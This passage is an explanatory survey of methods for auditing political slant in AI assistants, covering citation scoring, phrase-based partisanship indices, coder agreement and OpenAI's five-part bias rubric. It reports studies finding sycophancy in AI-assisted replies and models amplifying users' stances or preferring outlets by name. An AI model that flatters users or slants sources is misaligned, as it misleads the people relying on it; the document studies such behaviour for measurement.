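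Groseclose also argues in the book that a critic who had found a serious flaw could correct it, rerun the analysis and publish the result. Nyhan replies that nobody can do this, because the whole calculation depends on the assumption in dispute. Nyhan's argument is stronger. The original paper's most direct evidence that it had found the true centre is that three of the four moderators of the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the three outlets it scored as most centrist. That is some evidence that both campaigns found those journalists acceptable, but it hardly tests a method that counts citations of think tanks.

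The ranking of outlets is more reliable than their estimated distance from the centre. Gelman, in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, finds it "completely plausible" that the news media lean left on many issues, but doubts that the study measured an absolute level of bias and suggests looking at one issue at a time. The assumption of shared motives is even weaker for an assistant, because a legislator picks a source to win an argument, while an assistant's sources may depend largely on how a search engine ranks pages.

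### Scoring an outlet by its audience

Assistants seldom link to the think tanks on a list from 2005, so researchers usually score each website an assistant cites and average the scores. Many of these scores are based on the site's audience.

In a 2011 study of political segregation online, Gentzkow and Shapiro used web browsing data to compare how conservative the visitors to different news sites were. In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, scored news stories and sites by averaging the politics declared on the profiles of the users who shared them. In 2018 Robertson and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to American voter registration records to compare what Democrats and Republicans shared without relying on what people said about themselves.

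A simple score of this kind takes the share of Republicans in the sample who have shared a site, *r*, and the share of Democrats, *d*:

score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

A site's score runs from −1, when only Democrats share it, to +1, when only Republicans do. If 2 per cent of Republicans and 1 per cent of Democrats have shared the site, its score is 0.33. Using percentages of each party instead of raw numbers keeps the score from tilting towards whichever party has more members on the platform.

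Audience scores are easy to produce, cover a huge number of sites and don't require anyone to judge the content. But they measure content only indirectly. Budak and colleagues warned that small differences between outlets can produce large differences between their audiences. People also share articles to mock them. A site may attract Democrats because it covers a big city or foreign affairs, and a sports site's audience has some political make-up even if the site never mentions politics.

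Other researchers use ratings of the outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates more than 9,000 media sources, scores them from −10 for the extreme left to +10 for the extreme right. Positions on economic policy and on social values each make up 35 per cent of the score, and the balance of an outlet's straight news and the bias of its editorials each make up 15 per cent. Because each site gets a single score, a link to a news report in the *Wall Street Journal* is scored the same as a link to one of its editorials, whereas Groseclose and Milyo separated the two.

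### The links in assistants' answers

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, scored the links in answers to real users. The answers came from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better reply. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, about 9 per cent of them to news sites.

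For the politics of each site, Yang used DomainDemo, a set of audience scores derived from more than 1.5 million Twitter users matched to their voter registrations. He counted a site as left-leaning below −0.33, right-leaning above 0.33 and centre in between. These are the percentages in his text, with their totals added:

| Provider | Left | Centre | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
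| Google | 26.3 | 75.2 | 0.8 | 102.3 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 | 72.8 | 1.2 | 97.6 |

The totals for Google and Perplexity cannot be right. Swapping their centre figures makes the rows add up to 99.9 and 100.0, so the text probably has them the wrong way round. The correction doesn't affect the main result, which is that hardly any news links from any of the three went to right-leaning sites. Yang describes the pattern as a "pronounced liberal bias".

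The apparent size of that lean depends on the cut-offs. Under the simple score above, a site would count as centre unless one party was about twice as likely to share it as the other. Yang's centre includes the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian*, which many American conservatives would put on the left, and Groseclose and Milyo gave the *Times* about the same score as Joe Lieberman. Narrower cut-offs would move links out of the centre, perhaps to both the left and the right. An auditor should publish the average score or the whole distribution, so readers can apply their own cut-offs.

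The scores also mean less for sites outside the United States, because they reflect which American voters share a site and are a poor measure of where it stands in its own country. Yang's left-leaning group includes *El País* of Spain, *Le Monde* of France, *The Hindu* of India and the Russian business site RBC. Many of the other sites that count as news, such as Healthline and TechRadar, rarely cover politics.

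Most of the questions were not about politics. Yang used a statistical model to adjust for the topic and purpose of the question, the user's country and the length of the answer. The gap remained, with a baseline of 18.5 per cent left-leaning news links and 2.5 per cent right-leaning ones. An auditor still needs to ask political questions, because they can't tell from averages over so many everyday questions which sources an assistant uses when someone asks about abortion or immigration.

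A few outlets can also dominate the average. Reuters and the Associated Press, two news agencies, received 35 per cent of OpenAI's news links. OpenAI's result would shift noticeably if Reuters's DomainDemo score changed or if OpenAI stopped relying on Reuters.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang found no significant link between the sources' political leaning and the user's choice. So a company that tunes its assistant to please users may get no signal that its sources lean one way.

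Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent real users' queries to Google from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. They compared the sources cited in AI Overviews, the answers that Google writes above its search results, with the ordinary results for the same queries. AI Overviews cited significantly more centrist and right-leaning sources and significantly fewer left-leaning ones. This need not contradict Yang, who compared links to left-leaning sites with links to right-leaning ones, because an assistant's links can lean left and still do so less than ordinary search results.

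The two studies also used different scores. Aral and colleagues took theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check, which had ratings for only 18.7 per cent of the sites in AI Overviews and 20.8 per cent of those in ordinary results. The unrated sites, about four-fifths of the total, could lean either way. The queries came from general collections that include shopping and programming, so again the result describes searches in general rather than political ones.

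*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares the political leaning of the people, parties and issues in the output of AI models and search engines with Americans' media consumption, pre-election polls and the results of the 2020 election. As with an answer's conclusions, whether the output is judged biased can depend on which benchmark the auditor treats as neutral.

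In smaller countries, the sites an answer cites may have no published scores. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, asked experts to check the sources instead. They tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions with web search. Five experts reviewed 187 of these answers and flagged at least one source in 65 of them, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

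The system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. An average score for the cited sites could not have revealed this, because it includes only the sites that appear. An auditor should therefore also list in advance the sources a well-informed person would expect to see, and check which are missing. The developers could not easily steer the choice of sources. When they put a list of trusted sites in the system prompt, the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 per cent.

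### Separating the search engine from the model

A political lean in the sources an assistant cites may already be present in the search results the model receives. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2025) searched for 57 disputed topics in the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in September 2024. Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google did. The study calls Google's sources the most neutral in some passages and more left-leaning in others, so the difference between the engines is better established than Google's own position. Two assistants built on the same model could cite different outlets because they use different search engines.

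Poudel and Weninger also repeated each search with "Trump" or "Biden" added, and the searches with "Trump" returned more left-leaning sources on all three engines. They suggest that the engines may be correcting for the apparent politics of the query, or that outlets write more about politicians they oppose. If the second explanation is right, an assistant could cite mostly left-leaning sources about a Republican president and mostly right-leaning ones about a Democrat, even if it favored neither side.

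A model can add its own preference for some outlets over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. They hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and swapped them between articles in others. Showing the names strengthened most models' tendency to pass over the right-leaning article. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models often chose it. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

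The models tested were mostly small, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, and newer ones may behave differently. But the larger models in the study had stronger preferences, so the effect may not disappear as models grow. The design is worth copying because changing only the outlet's name rules out the search engine as the cause of any change in the assistant's choice.

An auditor who cannot swap names can compare the pages a search returned with the pages the assistant cited. Suppose a search returns 20 pages, three of them from right-leaning outlets, and the assistant cites five pages, none from the right. Picking five of the 20 at random would leave out all three about 40 per cent of the time, so one such answer is little evidence of slant. Over 100 similar answers, random picking would produce about 75 right-leaning links. If the auditor finds only 20, the model is probably filtering out right-leaning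 pages. This method works best if the product shows which pages it retrieved. Otherwise, the auditor can only approximate that list by entering the user's question into the search engine, since assistants often write their own queries.

The filtering may be justified, because one side may have more reliable outlets than the other. An assistant that picks sources only for their reliability will then cite that side more. Suppose that 50 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets meet some standard of accuracy and publish equally often. An assistant that ignores politics would give about 29 per cent of its partisan links to the right. If the actual figure is 5 per cent, uneven supply explains only part of the gap. Yang found that about 90 per cent or more of each provider's news links went to high-quality sources, which is consistent with a strong preference for reliability. However, he did not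 compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets of equal quality.

Comparing the reliability of cited sources requires ratings that are free of slant. Media Bias/Fact Check bases 40 per cent of its rating for factual reporting on failed fact-checks and 10 per cent on one-sidedness, so an outlet loses some credit for accuracy because it is partisan. An auditor could use only the record of failed fact-checks, though the choice of which claims to check may also be slanted. If the two sides trust different fact-checkers, the comparison is worth running with each set of ratings.

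### What a link leaves out

Many answers, including slanted ones, have no links to score, and how often links are missing can depend on the subject. Aral and colleagues found references in only 50 per cent of AI Overviews about Covid, compared with 92 per cent of those on other subjects. If an assistant omits sources mostly on disputed topics, its citation score will be based mainly on its answers about less disputed ones. An auditor should report the share of answers without links and the share of links without a rating alongside the score.

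OpenAI left web search out of its own evaluation of political bias, so the answers it tested would have contained few citations to score. A study of links also cannot confirm or refute what OpenAI found about the wording and balance of those answers.

The number of links per answer varies widely between products. For one group of complicated questions, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports an average of 3.4 sources per answer for ChatGPT and 17.7 for Perplexity. If an auditor pools all the links from one product, the answers with the most links will dominate the result. It is better to compute a score for each answer and then average those scores.

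A link also doesn't show how the answer used the source. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* distinguishes whether a source is selected from how much of it is absorbed into the text. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the two for ChatGPT's search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, and finds that among cited sources, long ones and Wikipedia got more than their share of the answer, while short ones and government sources got less. Perplexity also gave less space to sources with a negative tone, which could matter in politics if criticism of a government comes mostly from one side.

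If an assistant tones down a partisan source, as the AI browsers that Xia and colleagues tested sometimes did, the outlet's score will overstate the slant of the answer. The score can also have the wrong sign. If an answer links to a conservative editorial only to rebut it, a count of sites still records a right-leaning source. Groseclose and Milyo's coders would have excluded that citation because they read the sentence around it.

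An auditor can do the same by recording, for each link, which claim it is cited for, whether the answer endorses, attributes or rejects that claim, and how many words rely on the source. Suppose a 300-word answer on the minimum wage links to two left-leaning outlets and two right-leaning ones. The links are evenly split, but if 200 words draw on the left-leaning sources, 40 on the right-leaning ones and 60 on no source, then 83 per cent of the sourced text draws on left-leaning outlets. Whether that share indicates slant depends on what the 200 words argue, since a left-leaning newspaper may have supplied only the official unemployment rate.

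## Comparing an answer's wording with partisan speech

An auditor can measure the wording of every answer, including those that cite no sources. Wording can divide the parties sharply, as it does for the American tax on the assets of people who have died. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Republican Party had to train its members to say "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a senior Republican staffer's explanation that "estate tax" sounds as if it affects only the wealthy, while "death tax" sounds as if it affects everyone.

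Newspapers differed in the same direction. In 2005 the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it only 1.3 times as often. Gentzkow and Shapiro's index consists of 1,000 such phrases, selected by computer.

### Finding the partisan phrases

"What Drives Media Slant?" starts with the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in Congress. A program removed very common words such as "to" and "the", and cut the rest to their roots so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. It then counted how often each speaker used each two-word and three-word phrase.

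This produced millions of phrases, many of them useless for scoring a newspaper. Members of Congress often say "yield the remainder of my time", for example, but newspapers almost never print it. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore kept only two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. They call these limits arbitrary, but tightening them did not change the results much.

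To find the most partisan of the remaining phrases, they used a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the two parties' use of a phrase departs from equal use. Let *R* and *D* be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *R′* and *D′* the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Then

χ² = (*RD′* − *DR′*)² / [(*R* + *D*)(*R* + *R′*)(*D* + *D′*)(*R′* + *D′*)]

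The textbook version also multiplies this by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking. If both parties speak about equally often, the textbook value is roughly (*R* − *D*)² / (*R* + *D*). That gives 272 for "death tax", 92 for "estate tax", and 1 for a phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have ranked that last phrase first, because its ratio is infinite.

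The 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length make up the list. Many are rival names for the same thing, or rival ways of describing one policy:

| Subject | More Republican in 2005 | More Democratic in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the assets of the dead | death tax | estate tax |
| Reform of state pensions | personal accounts | private accounts |
| Lower taxes | tax relief | tax breaks |
| Foreign policy | war on terror | war in Iraq |

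Some of these differences were deliberate. In a 2005 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates never to say "private accounts", because two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" Social Security and only one-third would "privatize" it.

Other phrases are on the list because of what members of Congress were discussing. "Rosa Parks", "credit card" and "minimum wage" counted as Democratic, and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" as Republican. Both parties call a credit card by that name, so a politician who uses the phrase isn't choosing Democratic wording over Republican wording.

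### From phrase counts to a score

The next step uses members of Congress, whose politics are known, to learn what each phrase reveals. As a measure of a member's ideology, *y*, Gentzkow and Shapiro took George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. They also calculated each phrase's share of all the times the member used any of the 1,000 phrases, *f*ₚ. For each phrase *p*, they then fitted a straight line across the members:

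*f*ₚ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*

The slope *b*ₚ is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more. The intercept *a*ₚ is the predicted share for a member from a district where nobody voted for Bush.

For a newspaper, the shares are known and *y* is not. The index is the value of *y* that brings the predicted shares closest to the observed ones, by minimising the sum of (*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ − *b*ₚ*y*)² over all the phrases. Setting the derivative to zero gives

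*y* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

The score is an estimate of how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

The following example uses three phrases and invented values of *a* and *b*. Suppose an assistant's answer about taxes and wages uses "death tax" once, "estate tax" five times and "minimum wage" four times.

| Phrase | *a* | *b* | Share *f* | *f* − *a* | *b*(*f* − *a*) |
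|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| estate tax | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.08 |
| minimum wage | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.12, and the squared slopes add up to 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56. The score is 0.12 / 0.56, or about 0.21, so the wording resembles that of a member whose district gave Bush 21 per cent of the vote.

Suppose another user asks only about wages, and "minimum wage" is the only listed phrase in the answer. The shares are 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 0.14 / 0.56 = 0.25. This score is strongly Democratic, and it would be the same if the assistant had argued against raising the minimum wage, because the lean comes from the topic alone. That may be acceptable when scoring a newspaper, since its editors chose the topic, but here the user chose it.

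Short answers also give extreme scores. If "death tax" is the only listed phrase in an answer, the score is 1.68, which would mean that Bush won 168 per cent of the vote. An answer with no listed phrases has no score, because calculating the shares would require dividing by zero. Repeating a single phrase from the user can also change the score. The answer about taxes and wages scored 0.21, but would have scored 0.05 without its one use of "death tax".

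### How well the score tracks politics

When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual ideology. Ideology therefore accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in scores (0.61 squared). If newspapers' scores are as noisy as legislators', about 63 per cent of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise.

They also compared the index with ratings from Mondo Times, a website where readers rate newspapers from liberal to conservative. For newspapers with at least two raters and 25,000 uses of the listed phrases, the correlation was 0.40. This is a rough check because most papers had only a few ratings, and the raters judged opinion pages as well as news, while the index covers only news.

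The amount of text matters for judging these figures. The average newspaper used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, and papers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged more than 4,000. If an assistant used two listed phrases per answer, an auditor would need more than 2,000 answers to match the smaller newspapers.

A phrase list can give a text a very misleading score, as the example of the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, shows. Its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and Gentzkow and Shapiro left it out of their analysis. "African American", which strongly predicts liberal politics in Congress, made up a large share of the listed phrases found in the newspaper. In the *Defender*, the phrase may just describe the people the newspaper covers. An assistant that answers many questions about Black history would get a liberal score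 for the same reason. Before reporting an extreme score, an auditor should find out which phrases produced it and recalculate the score without them.

### Differences that come from too little text

In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) studied whether the two parties' speech had become more different since 1873. They found an error that can affect any phrase-by-phrase comparison of two sets of texts.

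They define partisanship as how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let *r*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ be the shares of phrase *j* in Republican and Democratic speech. An observer who starts out with no idea of the speaker's party, and then hears phrase *j*, should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρⱼ = *r*ⱼ / (*r*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ)

Partisanship is the probability that the observer will, on average, assign to the speaker's true party:

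π = ½ Σ *r*ⱼρⱼ + ½ Σ *d*ⱼ(1 − ρⱼ)

If the parties speak identically, π is 0.5. If they share no phrases at all, it is 1.

The error appears when a researcher calculates π directly from observed counts. Suppose two groups use the same 1,000 phrases, each equally often, but the researcher has a sample of only 100 phrases from each group. About 90 per cent of what one group says will not occur in the other group's sample, so most phrases will seem to belong to one side. The estimate of π will be about 0.95, although the true value is 0.5.

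Gentzkow and colleagues showed that this happens with real speeches by assigning speakers to parties at random. An accurate estimate would then have been 0.5 in every Congress, but the uncorrected method gave much higher figures. It also made past speech look far more partisan than it was. Excluding the rarest phrases did not solve the problem, even when the researchers discarded 99 per cent of the vocabulary.

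They used two corrections. One calculates ρ for each speaker's phrases from everyone else's speech, so that a speaker's own chance choices do not make those phrases look partisan. The other shrinks the estimated party difference for each phrase towards zero unless the counts strongly support it. With the second correction, an observer who heard a one-minute speech in the 1870s would have assigned a probability of about 54 per cent to the speaker's true party. The figure was 57 per cent in 1990 and 73 per cent in 2008.

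An auditor who compares an assistant's answers to liberal and conservative users has the same problem, usually with much less text. Some phrases will appear only in answers to conservatives by chance, even if the assistant treats everyone alike. The auditor can easily apply the same random test. For each pair of matched answers, the auditor randomly decides whether to swap the two labels, then recalculates the overall difference and repeats the process a thousand times. If the real difference is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the audit has not detected a lean.

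Gentzkow and colleagues also sorted phrases into 22 topics. The rise in partisanship came mainly from the parties using different words for the same topic. A speaker's choice of topic revealed much less about their party than their choice of phrase within it. An auditor of AI assistants can therefore hold the topic fixed and still measure partisan differences in wording.

The party associated with a phrase can change over time. "Minimum wage" was a Republican phrase in 1987–88, when Republicans used it about 37 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 19 times, but by 2005 it was on the list of Democratic phrases. "American people" leaned Democratic in 2007–08 and Republican in 2015–16. A phrase list therefore needs a date, and an auditor should not score a current assistant with the list from 2005.

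### Assistants scored against Congress

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) was the first paper to apply the method directly to AI models. Rozado used the same chi-square statistic to choose 1,000 two-word phrases for each party from speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022. Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, such as senators, judges and journalists. Of the 5,160 texts per model, 84 per cent were about named people.

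Instead of fitting a line for each phrase, Rozado compared each model's phrase frequencies with those of each party, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a measure of distance between two sets of frequencies. In its base-2 form, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The score is

divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

so a negative score means that the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. The subtraction should cancel some of the small-sample error, since a short text will look far from both parties.

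All 20 conversational models, the kind people use as assistants, were closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, leaned the same way but much less. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores can't be used to judge current assistants.

Rozado checked the method by applying it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and comparing the results with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, twice what Gentzkow and Shapiro found with reader ratings. This is good evidence that phrase counts can rank news outlets roughly correctly when each score is based on a year of articles. It does not show that a score of zero is neutral, or that the method would correctly rank text written by an assistant.

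A score of zero on this measure may not mean neutral wording. Rozado had trained two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, on politically slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, as expected, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones, even though its policy recommendations mostly matched its intended politics. If a deliberately right-wing model scores just above zero, a model with balanced views would probably score below zero. Some of the Democratic lean of the ordinary models may therefore come from the measure, although we can't tell how much from this result.

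Rozado speculates that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. "Health insurance" and "gun violence" come up in ordinary conversation more than "balanced budget" or "marine corps" do. The study's phrase filter could also have contributed. Rozado dropped phrases that were rare in the *New York Times* to remove congressional jargon. If the *Times* avoids some Republican expressions, the filter would have removed those too.

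An assistant's wording may also resemble one party's because it uses official names, such as "estate tax", which is the tax's legal name. An assistant that says "estate tax" nine times for every "death tax" scores about −0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1 when we compare only these two phrases with the counts from Congress in 2005. It would look strongly Democratic on this topic even if it preferred official terms for no political reason.

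### Why phrase lists travel badly

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, tested how well a model fitted to congressional speech works on another kind of text. They used the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases to predict the positions of members of Congress, as estimated from their votes. For members whose speeches had not been used to fit the model, the correlation between predicted and estimated positions was 0.85. They then applied the model to 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, that three trained people had rated from liberal to conservative. The correlation with these ratings was 0.225. With a different study's ratings of television news, it was 0.119.

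Dutta and colleagues conclude that partisan language is specific to its setting. They are probably right, but the amount of text and the dates also differed between Congress and television. The model scored each member of Congress on their pooled speeches, but had only about five minutes of talk for each score on television. The speeches were from 2015 and 2016, while the news dataset runs from 2013 to 2025. The amount of text may also explain why Rozado's correlation for news outlets was so much higher, since each outlet's score was based on a year of its articles. These explanations don't help an auditor who wants to score one answer, because an answer is usually shorter than 800 words and is unlike a speech in Congress.

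Short texts are hard to classify, even when they come from Congress. Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (*Media Slant is Contagious*, 2020) studied whether Fox News had influenced the slant of local newspapers. They fitted a phrase model to congressional speeches from 2005 to 2008 and used it to label individual texts as right-wing or not. It labelled 71 per cent of Republican speeches right-wing, but also 42 per cent of Democratic ones, even though it had been fitted to those same speeches.

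The model labelled 48 per cent of cable news transcripts from Fox News right-wing, compared with 34 per cent of those from its liberal rival MSNBC. It gave 17 per cent of the cable transcripts a score of exactly zero, compared with under 1 per cent of the speeches. Although the model labelled fewer than half of Fox's transcripts right-wing, it put the two channels in the right order. Averages over thousands of texts can therefore be informative even when the label on any one text is close to a guess.

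Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, applied the method to comments that people may have written with an AI model's help. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, covering the months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. They used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score each one from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

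After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the left relative to the year before, and those by conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 to the right. Replies that looked AI-assisted also moved further towards the politics of the post they answered than other replies did. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user writes.

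There are several reasons to doubt that the scores measure political positions:

- They barely agree with other measures. Wang and colleagues compared them with seven language models that classify political text, and none of the seven explained even 0.1 per cent of the variation. The correlations are statistically significant, but that means little with 6.9 million comments.
- At least half of the comments score zero, probably because they contain few or no listed phrases. Wang and colleagues say that a shift of 0.003 would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 per cent. When so many comments score zero, a tiny change is enough to do that.
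- The scores assign about 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, which is surprising on a site whose users lean left.
- "Federal income tax" is on both parties' lists of most partisan phrases.

The method for identifying AI-assisted comments is also weak. The detector gave the typical comment only a 16.5 per cent chance of having a human author, although three of the four periods in the sample predate ChatGPT.

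Even with a perfect detector, the result about replies could reflect sycophancy, repetition of the post's wording, or both. A reply to a post about "gun violence" will probably contain that phrase whether it agrees with the post or attacks it. AI-assisted comments were also longer on average, which gave them more chances to repeat the post's vocabulary.

The method does better when the reference text resembles the text being scored. Dutta and colleagues also used the approach of Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy to compare the wording of cable news segments with news on the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. For 224 segments, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.819 with the human ratings, far above 0.225 but below the 0.92 for a language model that read and rated each segment.

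For assistants, an auditor could build an equivalent reference set by asking committed supporters and opponents of a policy the same questions that the assistant will get. The auditor could then find the phrases that distinguish the two groups' answers and look for those phrases in the assistant's default responses.

### Comparisons that phrase counts can support

Phrase counts are most useful for comparing matched answers on one topic. Suppose an auditor puts the same questions to the old and new versions of an assistant. When we subtract one score from the other, the intercepts cancel:

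*y*₂ − *y*₁ = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ₂ − *f*ₚ₁) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Any contribution the topic makes to both answers' scores also cancels. In the three-phrase example, if the new version's only change is to replace the one use of "death tax" with "estate tax", the score falls from 0.21 to 0.04, and the auditor can attribute the drop to wording. Real answers will also differ in which subtopics they mention, so it is safer to compare only phrases that are rival names for the same thing.

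Another use is to test whether an assistant accepts one side's vocabulary more readily than the other's. The auditor asks one question in three wordings, with the Republican term, the Democratic term and a plain description, and records which term the assistant adopts as its own. The figures here are invented, for 100 answers to each wording:

| The user writes | Answers that adopt "death tax" | Answers that adopt "estate tax" | Neither |
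|---|---|---|---|
| "the death tax" | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| "the estate tax" | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| "the federal tax on what people leave when they die" | 1 | 95 | 4 |

This assistant usually replaces the Republican term and almost always keeps the Democratic one. That might be slant or a habit of using legal names. To find out, the auditor can add topics where Republicans prefer the legal name. For example, "partial-birth abortion" is in the title of a 2003 federal law, and Widmer and colleagues' model lists it as a Republican phrase. An assistant that uses the legal name for the tax but avoids it for the abortion procedure is not applying the legal-name rule consistently.

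A phrase list can also flag loaded terms for a person to check. A computer can search 100,000 answers for "death tax", "illegal aliens" or "privatization plan" and print the sentence around each match. The person reading them decides whether the assistant is using the term itself, attributing it to one side or explaining why people object to it. The list doesn't need accurate weights here, and the auditor can add terms that rarely come up in Congress. People from both parties should suggest these terms, since each side is quicker to notice the other's slogans.

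The search finds only the terms on the list. An answer that uses "estate tax" throughout and contains none of those terms can still give four reasons for keeping the tax and one for abolishing it.

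## Grading answers for balance with coders or models

Readers can see the imbalance in an answer that gives four reasons for keeping a tax and one for abolishing it. News researchers have long used human coders to record this kind of slant, and AI companies now use language models for much of this work, which can grade thousands of answers cheaply. An auditor using either kind of grader has to check whether another grader would give the same scores and whether the grading instructions describe slant at all.

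### How coders rate the news

Coding by hand usually limits a study to a few outlets, but Budak and colleagues used human coders on a larger scale. They collected 803,146 articles published in 2013 by 15 American outlets and trained a program to pick out the political ones. They recruited 749 people online to rate 10,502 of the political articles. Coders had to live in the United States, have a good record on the recruiting platform and pass a test of political knowledge, and each could rate at most 100 articles.

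The coders gave each article two ratings on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, one for how it treated members of the Democratic Party and one for how it treated members of the Republican Party. The researchers converted each rating to a number from −1 to 1, where positive numbers meant the treatment helped Republicans, and averaged the two. An article that was somewhat negative about Democrats (0.5) and neutral about Republicans (0) scored 0.25.

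Two coders rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. This let the researchers check whether coders were judging the outlet's reputation instead of the text. The ratings were similar whether or not coders saw the name, and the main results use only the ratings from coders who did not see it. The ratings also did not correlate with the coders' own party.

The two coders agreed 81 per cent of the time. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who mostly choose "neutral" will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

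κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose each coder calls 70 per cent of articles neutral, 20 per cent left-leaning and 10 per cent right-leaning, which is roughly the mix Budak and colleagues found in the *New York Times*'s news reports. The coders would then agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of articles, and an observed agreement of 81 per cent would give a kappa of about 0.59.

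The outlets ranked in the expected order, but their scores were close together. The *Times* scored −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a gap of 0.16. When a coder moves one party's rating by a single step, the article's score changes by more than that. Fox's opinion pieces averaged 0.28 and its news reports only 0.03. Nearly all the outlets were negative about both parties on average, and the partisan ones criticised one party more rather than praising the other.

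These questions would not work well for grading an assistant's answers. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring a party. Most answers about the minimum wage need not mention either party, so coders would rate even one-sided answers as neutral. Graders need instructions for judging the arguments in an answer and how the assistant treats the user.

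### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI wrote such instructions for its October 2025 evaluation after looking for patterns in its models' answers. The instructions cover five kinds of bias. The examples here are invented and are based on a question about the minimum wage.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts | Putting the user's phrase "job killer" in scare quotes |
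| User escalation | Adopting the user's stance and amplifying it | "You're right to be furious at these greedy employers" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own | "I think the wage should rise" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view when the user has not asked for one side | Four reasons for a rise and one against |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss wage policy" |

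The grader was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies. It listed an answer's problems of each kind and gave the answer an overall score from 0, for no bias, to 1. OpenAI also wrote a reference answer to each question as an example of an objective reply, and used these answers to develop the instructions and check the grader.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation, and refusals were rare.

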